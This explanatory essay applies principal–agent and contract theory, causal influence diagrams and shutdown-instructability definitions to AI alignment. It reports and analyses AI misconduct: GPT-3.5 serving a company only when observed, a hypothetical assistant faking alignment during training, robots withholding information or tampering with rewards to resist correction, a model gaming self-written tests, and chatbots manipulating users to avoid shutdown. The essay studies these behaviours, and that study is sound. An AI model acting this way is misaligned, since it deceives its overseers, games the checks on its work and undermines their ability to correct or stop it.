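Expected loss ignores how good the gambles are, so it can't be used to compare two people who face different ones. Herrmann and colleagues therefore subtract the expected gain from the winning gambles each person accepts, and recommend delegating if the agent's net score is no higher than the principal's. The net score counts a missed win twice, once by lowering the gain and again by adding to the loss, so comparing net scores is not the same as comparing the principal's expected payoffs. In the five-box example, the net scores are −0.11 for Alice, the principal, and −1.57 for Bob, the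 agent. If Alice took the difference of 1.46 as the most she should pay Bob, she might agree to a fee of 1.3 and end up worse off.

The double counting can also reverse the recommendation. Suppose a box contains −10 or 12 with equal probability. Alice always opens it and gets 1 on average. Bob can see inside and never opens a −10, but half the time he doesn't bother to open a 12, so he gets her 3 on average. Her net score is 5 − 6 = −1 and his is 3 − 3 = 0. Lower is better, so by that criterion she should decide alone, even though she would get more by delegating to Bob. A principal should compare expected payoffs instead.

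In the example with Bob's private stake, the net score gives the right answer despite a miscalculation in the paper. Herrmann and colleagues report a gain of 32/12 for Bob, but their table and definition give 33/12. The published version repeats the error. Bob's score should therefore be −1 rather than −0.917, compared with −2 for Alice.

An agent's reach can matter more than its alignment. If the agent's worst option is better for Alice than her own best option, she should delegate to it even if it is trying to make her as badly off as possible. Reach can also count against delegating to a perfectly aligned agent. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiations, which a person might never enter. An agent could handle each of these negotiations better than its principal would and still leave her worse off than if she had stayed out of them.

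### How much alignment is enough

The theorem about delegating every decision gives as sharp a cutoff as objective matching does, but there is no such cutoff for delegating a limited range of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that developers need ways to judge when a system is aligned enough for a particular use, instead of simply pursuing perfect alignment.

That seems right as advice about delegation, but it doesn't give us a weaker definition of alignment. The hostile agent with excellent options is worth delegating to but is not aligned in any sense. Whether to delegate also depends on the principal's alternatives. If Ana gets worse at judging the weather, the commissioned assistant becomes more worth using, even though it hasn't changed.

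The advice also relies on knowing the range of decisions the assistant will face. For an assistant that only books travel, Ana could estimate this range from past trips. A general-purpose assistant faces a range much closer to all possible decisions, and it may influence which decisions come up. The commissioned assistant could suggest more trips in uncertain weather, where its commission does the most damage. The framework can represent this as a change in μ, but Ana would have to anticipate it.

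Herrmann and colleagues defend their assumption that both parties maximise expected utility partly by arguing that it makes the problem easier. If delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and we understand how it decides, we should expect an opaque agent to be harder to trust. This argument holds up well for the theorem about delegating everything. Ana's preferences don't run in a circle, so an agent whose preferences do must disagree with her about at least one pair of options, unless she is indifferent between all of them.

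The score for a known range doesn't need the assumption. Its formula uses the principal's probabilities and utilities but only the agent's choices, so in principle we could calculate it for a neural network from a record of its decisions. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn whether to delegate by trying both options and recording the results, and in their preliminary simulations a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice. But in the example with Bob's private stake, delegating and not delegating differ by an average of only 1/12 per box, while the payoffs range from −5 to 8, so Alice would need about 27,000 tries of each before the difference stood out clearly from chance. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error suits only repeated decisions with low stakes. A record of Bob's choices is also of little use to her once the range changes.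 If she knew his beliefs and utilities, she could work out what he would do with a box that neither of them had seen before.

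## Incentives that align an agent without changing what it values

Ana can keep the commissioned assistant and still get the bookings she wants by charging it 5 for every flight. The charge cancels the commission, so a flight is worth as much to the assistant as it is to her, and it books one only when the probability of a storm is below 0.4. Its value loss is then zero, although it still values commissions as much as before.

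Economists study such arrangements with the *principal–agent model*. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes a simple version. The principal offers a contract that makes the agent's pay depend on some result. The agent chooses an action, which the principal can't see. Chance also affects the result, and the agent then gets whatever the contract specifies. Let y be what the result is worth to the principal, w the payment and c(a) the cost of action a to the agent. The principal picks a contract and an action a that maximise E[y − w], subject to two constraints:

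- *Participation*: E[w | a] − c(a) ≥ ū, where ū is what the agent could get elsewhere. Otherwise it won't accept the contract.
- *Incentive compatibility*: E[w | a] − c(a) ≥ E[w | a′] − c(a′) for every other action a′. Otherwise it will accept and then do something else.

Neither constraint requires the agent to care about y. Suppose an assistant values only money and also earns 5 per flight. A charge of 5 per flight makes it indifferent between flights and trains. If Ana also pays it a tenth of what each trip turns out to be worth to her, it gets 0.6 for a train, 1 for a flight in clear weather and nothing for a flight in a storm. It then books as she would, though it still values only money.

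Participation can make this expensive. Say Ana's utilities are in euros, half her trips have a storm probability of 0.2 and half have 0.5, and the mercenary assistant could earn €5 a trip by booking flights for somebody else. Under her contract it earns €0.70 a trip on average, so she has to add a fixed fee of €4.30. The fee doesn't affect its bookings, because it gets the fee whatever it books. After subtracting the €2.50 a trip she collects in charges, the contract costs her €2.50 and improves her average trip by only €0.50, so she would do better to let the assistant keep its commissions. An AI system can't normally turn the job down, so its designers rarely face this problem and mostly have to worry about incentive compatibility.

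### When the charge stops

If Ana drops the charge, or can't apply it because she can't see a booking, the commissioned assistant goes back to its old choices.

| | No charge | Charge of 5 | Charge of 5, but Ana can't see the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned assistant, storm probability 0.2 | flight | flight | flight |
| Commissioned assistant, storm probability 0.5 | flight | train | flight |
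| Faithful assistant, storm probability 0.2 | flight | train | flight |
| Faithful assistant, storm probability 0.5 | train | train | train |

An agent has *aligned incentives* if the principal's preferred action is best for it under the payments in force. It has *aligned utilities* if it shares the principal's utility function, in which case it would choose that action even without payments. With the charge in place, the commissioned assistant has aligned incentives but not aligned utilities.

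The charge makes the faithful assistant's choices worse. A flight is then worth at most 5 to it, so it always takes the train, and Ana loses 2 whenever the storm probability is 0.2. Since the same contract corrects the other assistant's choices, Ana has to know which assistant she has before she writes it.

Economists call the problem of unseen bookings *hidden action*, or moral hazard, and the problem of not knowing the assistant's type *hidden information*, or adverse selection. Occasional checks help with hidden action. If Ana checks one booking in ten and charges 50 for each flight she finds, the average charge per flight is still 5, as long as the assistant can't tell which bookings she will check.

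When the problem is hidden information, she could raise the stakes by paying either assistant nine times what each trip is worth to her and recovering the money through a fixed fee. The faithful assistant books as before. The commissioned assistant now compares its commission of 5 with ten times her utility, so it flies when the storm probability is below 0.45, instead of 0.9. The limiting case is "selling the firm", in which the agent pays a lump sum and keeps everything the project earns. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that this achieves the ideal result even when the agent has private information about its costs, provided that it can afford the price and doesn't mind risk. Agents who dislike risk should keep a smaller share. In Gibbons's version the best share is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance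 due to chance, and c″ is how fast extra effort gets harder.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest learning an AI system's type from its willingness to ask. At a storm probability of 0.5, letting Ana decide leaves the commissioned assistant 4 worse off and the faithful assistant no worse off. They acknowledge that a strategic system could undermine this test by asking only when it expects to agree with the answer. The commissioned assistant could look very deferential by consulting Ana about every trip with a storm probability outside the range from 0.4 to 0.9.

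### Paying for the wrong thing

Paying a bonus of nine times a trip's value requires somebody to know that value. Ana could save money by claiming that every trip was awful. So most contracts pay for something that both sides can verify, which gives the agent a reason to improve that instead of the trip.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by how distorted it is and how risky. The cost of distortion takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose an assistant puts effort a₁ into finding low fares and a₂ into finding convenient connections. Ana gets f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, or f · a. The contract pays a bonus of b for each point of a score, g · a, and the effort costs the assistant ½(a₁² + a₂²). It therefore maximises b(g · a) − ½|a|², which it does by choosing a = bg. The surplus, meaning Ana's benefit minus the cost of the effort, is

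S(b) = b(f · g) − ½b²|g|²

Payments drop out because they only move money between the two. The best bonus rate, which Gibbons also gives, is

b* = (f · g)/|g|² = (|f|/|g|) · cos θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. Substituting it gives a surplus of ½|f|² · cos²θ. If Ana could pay for f · a directly, the assistant would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². So the best contract based on the score achieves a fraction cos²θ of the ideal.

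If fares and connections matter equally but the score counts only fares, then f = (1, 1), g = (1, 0) and θ is 45°. The best bonus rate is 1. The assistant then puts effort of 1 into fares and none into connections, which gives a surplus of ½, compared with an ideal of 1. Raising the rate further lowers the surplus. At a rate of 2 it is 0, because the cost of the effort equals the value it produces, and at 3 it is −1.5. In this model, doubling the best rate always reduces the surplus to 0.

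An angle of 10° loses only 3% of the surplus, while 60° loses 75%. The STARC distances between reward functions also use an angle, but they bound the principal's loss when an agent pursues its own reward as hard as it can. Here the principal chooses how strongly to reward the score, and at 90° she pays no bonus. The fraction cos²θ is therefore the share of surplus kept under a well-tuned contract, and an AI system that maximises the score without restraint can do far worse.

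A principal should judge a score by the actions it encourages, not by how closely it correlates with what she wants. In an example from Gibbons, a division's earnings and the company's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet paying managers for earnings leads them to neglect the long term. A developer who picks a reward function because it correlates with users' satisfaction in existing data could make the same mistake.

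This calculation assumes that work on fares doesn't make work on connections any harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, mostly assume that an agent has one stock of attention to divide. Suppose an assistant will spend two hours on each trip for a fixed wage, divided however Ana likes, and a trip is worth √(t₁t₂) to her after t₁ hours on fares and t₂ on connections. An hour on each makes the trip worth 1. If she adds even the smallest bonus for low fares, the assistant spends both hours on fares and the trip is worth nothing to her. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when good measures of some of the work are available. Their main example is teachers, who critics fear will stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill what the tests cover if schools pay them by test scores.

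They also consider remedies other than pay. A principal can remove the rewards for competing activities, which in Ana's case would mean forbidding commissions instead of offsetting them. The principal can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one agent with a strong bonus and the rest to another with a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the agent already has the principal's objective, the ideal result requires no incentive pay. This is the contract-theory version of objective matching. But once a contract is in place, an agent with matching values is not necessarily the best one to hire. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that firms do best to choose managers who are biased toward whatever the firm measures badly. In the fares example, suppose the contract pays a bonus of 1 for fares. An assistant that cares about connections but not fares puts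 effort of 1 into each, as Ana would want. An assistant with her exact values would put effort of 2 into fares.

### What a contract leaves out

A *complete contingent contract* would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can almost never write one, and that designers can't write a complete reward function for much the same reasons. Nobody can think of every contingency, and drafting terms for the foreseeable ones takes effort. Courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't verify, just as engineers can't give a system goals that no known method can teach it. People sometimes leave gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later or to have a third party settle the matter.

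A contract that looks complete may still omit some situations. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this gap to the reward in a boat-racing game, where OpenAI rewarded a system for points and the system kept circling some targets instead of finishing the race. They conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

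People manage with incomplete contracts because other rules fill the gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room, and one day a vase is in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same contract walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract that both she and her employer could predict when they signed.

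A fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" can't replace this knowledge. If the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody minds about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn, in context, and that give those actions negative weight. They don't propose programming in any particular community's norms.

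Predicting what people would condemn is the easier part of this proposal, because it depends on knowledge and a more capable system should get better at it. That knowledge alone wouldn't make the system give condemned acts negative weight. A worker who doesn't care about vases still has fines and dismissal to consider, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such outside penalties seem hard to transfer to AI. They look instead to a counterpart of guilt, a loss that the system itself assigns to wrongful acts. Adding that loss would change the system's utility function, so filling the gaps in its contract requires some alignment of values.

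### How well the model fits AI

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace AI misalignment entirely to missing information, so assistance games leave out any conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also start from missing information, but add that it can lead to a conflict once a system has been given a reward that differs from what people value.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that differing values are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem between people. A principal with full information can write a contract that gets an agent with different values to act as the principal wants, while an agent who shares the principal's aims can still act badly if the two know different things. The paper makes an exception for AI, where a wrongly specified objective can cause the problem by itself.

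The claim about sufficiency holds for behaviour. If Ana sees everything, she can control what the commissioned assistant books. But its values still differ from hers, so by objective matching it is as misaligned as before.

The claim about necessity depends on who lacks the information. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remark implies that hidden action is harmless when principal and agent share an objective, so Ana doesn't need to watch the faithful assistant. She loses out when the assistant itself lacks information, for example because its forecast is out of date. Paying it to give her trips more weight wouldn't help, since it already shares her objective.

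Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, doubt that training can remove the conflict. Developers train a language model once, on feedback from a small group (40 contractors for GPT-3.5), and millions of people with different values then use it. A model could in principle adopt the aims of its current user, but developers don't want it to do that for every request.

Phelps and Ranson tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved when a customer and a company wanted different things. Each model played a shop's chatbot, prompted to act in the customer's best interests but also to represent the company, whose values stood in for those a model gets from training. In one scenario, the company was OpenAI, and the customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. In every usable answer, the chatbot chose the comedy.

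In the other scenario the company was Shell. The prompt described the chatbot as a climate sceptic committed to Shell's profits, while the customer cared about the environment and preferred an electric car. The choice was between a Tesla and a petrol Porsche. Phelps and Ranson also varied who would read the model's explanation: Shell, the customer, both or neither. They asked for 30 answers in each condition, at each of two settings for randomness. Adding up their results gives the number of times each model bought the Porsche:

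| | Shell would read the explanation | Shell wouldn't read it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80 of 117 | 2 of 92 |
| GPT-4 | 120 of 120 | 113 of 120 |

GPT-3.5 mostly served Shell when Shell would read its reasons, and almost always served the customer otherwise. This looks like the commissioned assistant's response to unseen bookings. GPT-4 nearly always bought the Porsche. Phelps and Ranson call GPT-4's behaviour more rigid. They suggest that GPT-3.5's sensitivity to who is informed could be an advantage for safety, because transparency rules could influence such a model. But a model that changes its choice when it is unobserved can also pass an audit and misbehave afterwards.

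The experiment can't show that either model had values of its own, because the prompt gave conflicting instructions and the models may have weighed them differently. It involved no payment or penalty, so it tested only the effect of being observed, and a single purchase is weak evidence about conflicts of interest in general. GPT-3.5 also gave no usable answer in 28 of the 120 trials where Shell wouldn't read its reasons, and both models are now several generations old.

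### Rewards as contracts

A similar problem appears when developers adjust a language model to suit its users. They usually reward it for good responses but penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour, which keeps its writing fluent. If the original model gives response y with probability ρ₀(y), r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty (a Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best adjusted probabilities are

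ρ(y) ∝ ρ₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats reward design as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The leader chooses a reward function, and the model is the follower. The reward corresponds to a contract, and the penalty corresponds to the agent's cost of effort. The game has no participation constraint, but it caps the reward, which limits how far the model can drift.

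In one example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The slanted answer is worth 1 to the user and the neutral one 2. With β = 1 and her true utilities as the reward, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and her expected utility is 1.23. Rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one raise the neutral answer's share to 69% and her expected utility to 1.69.

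Those rewards are still a rescaling of her utilities, so they pass objective matching. With more responses, the best reward usually isn't a rescaling. Wang and colleagues prove that it gives the maximum to every response whose utility is above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the user's resulting expected utility. Suppose an assistant proposes a worthless itinerary 90% of the time and itineraries worth 6 and 10 to Ana 5% of the time each. Let β be 1 and the cap 3. Her utilities, scaled to fit under the cap, are 0, 1.8 and 3, and give her 5.37 on average. Rewards of 0, 3 and 3 give her 5.52. The second set gives the assistant no reason to prefer the itinerary worth 10 to the one worth 6, but Ana gains more than she loses because the assistant proposes the worthless one less often.

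Like Ana's charge, this reward works only for an assistant with the bias it offsets. An assistant that maximised the reward without any pull toward its old behaviour could book the itinerary worth 6 every time and leave her 4 worse off.

Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version on two small language models, using the reward to steer each response as the model wrote it. The smoothed version achieved the highest average reward in all their settings. GPT-4 judged its responses at least as good as those from the unshaped reward in about 67% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. Wang and colleagues leave its use in training to future work.

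They describe the model as responding to an incentive, but the formula would be the same if the reward simply pushed the model's behaviour. One way to tell a payment from such a force is to stop it and see whether the behaviour reverts. Steering a model as it writes doesn't change its parameters, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the reward is switched off, as it did when the charge was cancelled. Training does change the parameters, so the new behaviour continues after the rewards end, and in this respect training is more like forming an employee's habits than paying her.

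Training rewards could still act as payments to a system that understood its situation. If the commissioned assistant knew that booking flights in bad weather during training would lead its developers to train away its interest in commissions, it would have a reason to book trains until training ended and then go back to flights. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a similar possibility, in which a robot that expects people to rewrite its reward withholds information to preserve its current one. The assistant's good behaviour in training would then satisfy incentive compatibility, but Ana could not infer from it that the assistant shared her values.

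## Causal diagrams of what an agent has reason to influence

The commissioned assistant had a reason to hide its interest in commissions during training, because its bookings affected what its developers did to it, which in turn affected its later commissions. Causal diagrams let us look for such chains before anyone builds the system. Each chain runs from an agent's decision, through something in the world, to the agent's utility. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, notes that incentives help to predict behaviour even when we don't fully understand how a system works inside.

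### Drawing the diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is the graph of a causal model with the agent's decisions and utilities marked. The arrows never form a loop, and none starts at a utility. An arrow into a decision, such as the one from the forecast to the booking, means the agent sees that variable before it chooses. In the commissioned assistant's diagram, the commission and the value of the trip are both utilities, and the booking has an arrow to each. The faithful assistant's diagram is the same but without the commission.

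The diagram contains no numbers, so Everitt and colleagues say that it *admits* an incentive if some choice of numbers that fits the arrows would produce that incentive. They define four kinds of incentive and give a test for each that uses only the arrows. They prove that the tests are sound, meaning that no choice of numbers can produce an incentive that a test rules out, and complete, meaning that every incentive a test doesn't rule out is produced by some choice of numbers. The proofs cover a single decision, but choosing a whole policy can count as one.

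Researchers still use these diagrams. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### What an agent would use

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could get a higher expected utility by seeing it before deciding. When forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5 are equally common, the faithful assistant gets Ana 7 on average. If it could see the actual weather, it would fly on the 65% of days that are clear and take the train on the rest, for an average of 8.6.

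To test a variable X, we add an arrow from X to the decision and check whether X is still connected to the utilities that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent sees. Two variables are connected if there is an unblocked path between them, following arrows in either direction. Knowing a variable on the path blocks the path, unless two of the path's arrows meet head to head at that variable. In that case, the path is blocked until we know the variable or something it affects. The test is sound because, if every path is blocked, each option has the same expected utility whatever X is, given everything else the agent sees, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring X.

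There is a *response incentive* on X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision. The assistant never sees the weather, but the weather changes the forecast, which changes the booking. To test for a response incentive, we delete the arrows into the decision from observations that are useless by the previous test, then look for a directed path from X to the decision. If there is no such path, there can't be a response incentive on X, because some optimal policy ignores the useless observations, and under that policy a change in X can't affect the decision.

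An example from Everitt and colleagues shows how value of information differs from a response incentive. A university's system predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects their education and therefore their grades, and that gender affects neither school nor grades. Race has no value of information, because it would not improve the prediction once the school is known. But there is a response incentive on race, because a different race could mean a different school and so a different prediction. If the university removes the school from the system's inputs, the response incentive on race disappears and race gains value of information. There is no response incentive on gender in either design, even though gender is an input.

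### What an agent would control

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing the rule g for how the variable depends on its causes:

max over π of E[U under π] < max over π and g of E[U under π, with g as the rule for X]

X passes the test if there is a directed path from X to a utility after the useless observations are deleted. Without such a path, changing the rule that sets X affects neither the utilities nor anything the agent needs to see. The weather and the forecast both pass, since the assistant would gain from making every day clear and from making the forecast more accurate.

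But the assistant can't control the weather. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) makes the same point about a chess program, which would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it has no way to make that happen.

An *instrumental control incentive* covers only what the agent can influence. Let X_d be the value that X would have had if the agent had made decision d. The incentive exists if, in some situation the agent may face, there is a decision d for which every optimal policy π* satisfies

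E[U with X set to X_d | what the agent sees] ≠ E[U | what the agent sees]

where both expectations are under π*. The agent's actual decision stays the same on both sides. Only X changes, along with whatever X affects, so the formula isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through X.

The diagram admits this incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, the two sides are equal. If the decision can't reach X, then X_d is X, and if X can't reach a utility, then setting X to X_d doesn't change U.

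### A recommender that polarises its users

Everitt and colleagues apply the tests to a system that chooses posts to get clicks. A user's original opinion affects the system's model of that opinion, which the system sees before choosing a post. The post and the original opinion determine the user's later opinion, and the post and the later opinion determine whether the user clicks. The arrows allow these incentives:

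| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | yes | yes | yes | no |
| System's model of it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Later opinion | no | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks | no | no | yes | yes |

Suppose a user clicks on a post with probability 0.2, plus 0.3 if the user is polarised, plus 0.1 if the post is moderate. A polarising post polarises the user, while a moderate one leaves the user's opinion unchanged. For a user who isn't yet polarised, the click probability is 0.3 with a moderate post and 0.5 with a polarising one, so the optimal system shows the polarising post. If that post had left the user's opinion unchanged, as the moderate post does, the click probability would have been only 0.2. Because 0.2 differs from 0.5, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. If the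 system could set opinions directly, it could raise the click probability to 0.6 by making users polarised and showing them moderate posts.

Now suppose a quarter of users arrive already polarised. The system does best by showing them moderate posts, so it averages 0.525 if it can identify them and 0.5 if it can't. A user's original opinion therefore has value of information when the system can't see the opinion or a model of it. When the system has a reliable model, there is a response incentive on the original opinion.

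Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion. The user's later opinion then has no path to the system's utility. For a user who wasn't polarised, the predicted rate is 0.3 for a moderate post and 0.2 for a polarising one, so the system chooses the moderate post. The redesign lowers the actual click rate from 0.5 to 0.3.

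The click model must predict the original user's clicks. If the designers train it on people who had been reading polarising posts for weeks, it may attribute clicks caused by polarisation to the posts themselves. It could then predict 0.5 for a polarising post, and the system would go back to polarising people. Everitt and colleagues propose training the model on posts offered one at a time.

### From incentives to alignment

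Everitt and colleagues offer these tests for analysing designs, not as a definition of alignment. But Ana could use them to check whether her assistant's utility depends on what she values, whether it depends on anything she wants left alone, and whether the assistant responds to her instructions.

In the diagram for an assistant that values only money, an arrow runs from the booking to the commission, but no path runs through the value of the trip. This is a clear warning, because the assistant has no reason to make the trip good. Paying it a share of the trip's value would add the path, but that is much less reassuring than the missing path is worrying. An assistant whose utilities were exactly the opposite of Ana's would have the same diagram as the faithful assistant, because its utility also depends on how her trips turn out.

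The tests are more useful for things she wants left alone. If no path runs from the assistant's decisions through her opinions to its utility, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on them, whatever the numbers in the model are and however capable it becomes. Ruling out this incentive does not require anyone to decide which opinions she ought to have.

Responding to instructions is necessary for obedience but not sufficient, because an assistant that always did the opposite of its instructions would also be responding to them.

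### Ignoring one path

Redesigning the reward by hand is awkward when an agent's decisions affect many things at once. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as a person's political beliefs may be. Let Z be the delicate part, and Z_ā the value it would have if the agent took some default action ā. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

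E[U with action a, and Z set to Z_ā]

So the agent counts every effect of its action except those that pass through Z. The designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted default policy, by assuming a rule for how Z normally develops, or by using Z's present value. They use the last method when they reward the recommender for clicks predicted from the original opinion.

In a small example from the paper, an agent can take a long path worth 1 or a short path worth 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. An agent that calculates as if the person will stay put sees no benefit in pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it now calculates with the person in the river. It would also have no reason to pull the person out, because the method only makes the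 agent leave the person alone, not look after them.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. The preferences still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove.

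Measuring the objective is also difficult because it requires a situation that never occurs, in which the rest of the world responds to the agent's action while the user's opinion develops as if the agent had acted differently. A simulation can produce this situation, but experiments generally can't once the effects last more than one step.

### Tampering with the reward

The reward function of a real system is usually a program on a computer, so the system may be able to influence it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the function from tampering with the information it receives, for instance by covering a camera. Each appears in a causal diagram as a path from the agent's action to the reward, through the reward function in the first case and through its input in the second.

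In the running example, an agent pushes three rocks and a diamond around a grid. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. It can properly earn at most 1 per step. If it could edit the reward function so that each rock counted as +1, it could push everything into the goal area and earn 4 per step, although the original function would give this result −2.

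One remedy is for the agent to judge future states by its present reward function, which removes the arrow from the future function to the reward. The plan to edit the function then scores −2. However, another path may remain, because tomorrow's function affects what the agent does tomorrow, which affects how many rocks end up in the goal area, and the agent cares about that today. If its user wants to change the function tomorrow, the agent has a reason to prevent the change, even if the present function is mistaken. To block this path too, the agent has to plan as though it will keep following the present function.

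A more recent method shortens the agent's horizon. Suppose the recommender shows a user one post a day, and a post doesn't change the user's opinion until the next day. Showing a polarising post and then a moderate one earns 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 clicks, while showing two moderate posts earns 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A system trained on the two-day total will polarise the user on the first day, while a system trained only on each day's clicks won't.

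Such a system won't plan ahead for good purposes either. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds to each step's reward an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on later states and rewards, whereas ordinary training creates one on all of them.

They tried the method on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which first wrote tests for a coding problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With the new method, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

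The method leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. If the overseer waits to see an action's outcome before approving it, the path through later events returns, and Farquhar and colleagues find that the tampering can return too. They also warn that removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is absent, since a model may have acquired aims that its rewards don't encourage. They don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because it may also keep a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

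### Defining human control

An agent's response to instructions has to be the right one, and the person has to be in a position to give the right instruction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define both requirements for the instruction to shut down. In their diagram, an agent's first decision affects whether the human asks it to shut down (H = 0). The request affects the agent's second decision, which affects whether it actually shuts down (S = 0), and that affects the human's utility U. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

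- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone makes the request, the agent shuts down.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, continuing has a lower expected utility for her than stopping.
- *Caution*: E[U with S set to 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would not leave her below some acceptable level, which we set at 0.

The definition of obedience uses an intervention because a record of past requests may not be enough. A chatbot that charms every user out of asking it to stop has never disobeyed anyone, but it might ignore a request if a user made one. For vigilance, the expected utility of continuing depends on what the agent will actually do, so a user whom it has deceived into expecting something better may fail to ask it to stop when she should. Caution rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that its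 user is afraid to turn it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. When stopping would be better for her, vigilance ensures that she asks the agent to stop, and obedience ensures that it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would give her an expected utility of at least 0.

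They compare this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires the agent to stop whenever stopping is better for the human, whether or not she asks. Suppose talking to a chatbot is worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the rest, and stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys users without manipulating them gives an average of 0.5. So does one that manipulates each user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. Both are shutdown aligned, but only the first leaves users in control. In Carey and Everitt's version of this example, if a user came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would be worth −1 to her.

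Their main theorem generalises this idea. An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if running it remains at least as good for the human as shutting it down, however her values and behaviour change, provided that the changes don't make her less vigilant. This condition is a reasonable account of what it means to control something, and value loss under her present utility function doesn't measure control in this sense.

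The definition concerns an agent's behaviour rather than its motives, which Carey and Everitt count as an advantage because testing it doesn't require access to the agent's internals. But it permits some manipulation. An agent could meet the definition while curing cancer and manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, as long as the user was still better off letting it continue. Whether an agent meets the definition also depends on the human, since some people are harder to keep vigilant than others.

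Building such an agent is harder than defining one. *Utility indifference* compensates an agent exactly for the utility it loses by being shut down, so that it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown request. *Causal indifference* makes the agent prepare for both receiving and not receiving the request, while ignoring its own influence on which happens. Both remove the incentive to influence the request, but neither gives the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises a reward subject to the three conditions, so it works by construction. But two of the conditions refer to the human's true utility function, and a developer who knew that function could simply have the agent maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits and penalising irreversible effects.

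### What the arrows leave out

A commission of 0.01 and a commission of 5 have the same diagram, so the tests can't rank incentives by strength. This seriously limits their use for a general-purpose assistant, because almost anything it does might slightly affect its user's opinions, which might slightly affect its reward. A diagram that includes every such effect would admit nearly every incentive. The tests are most informative when designers can remove an arrow completely, for example by choosing what to calculate a reward from.

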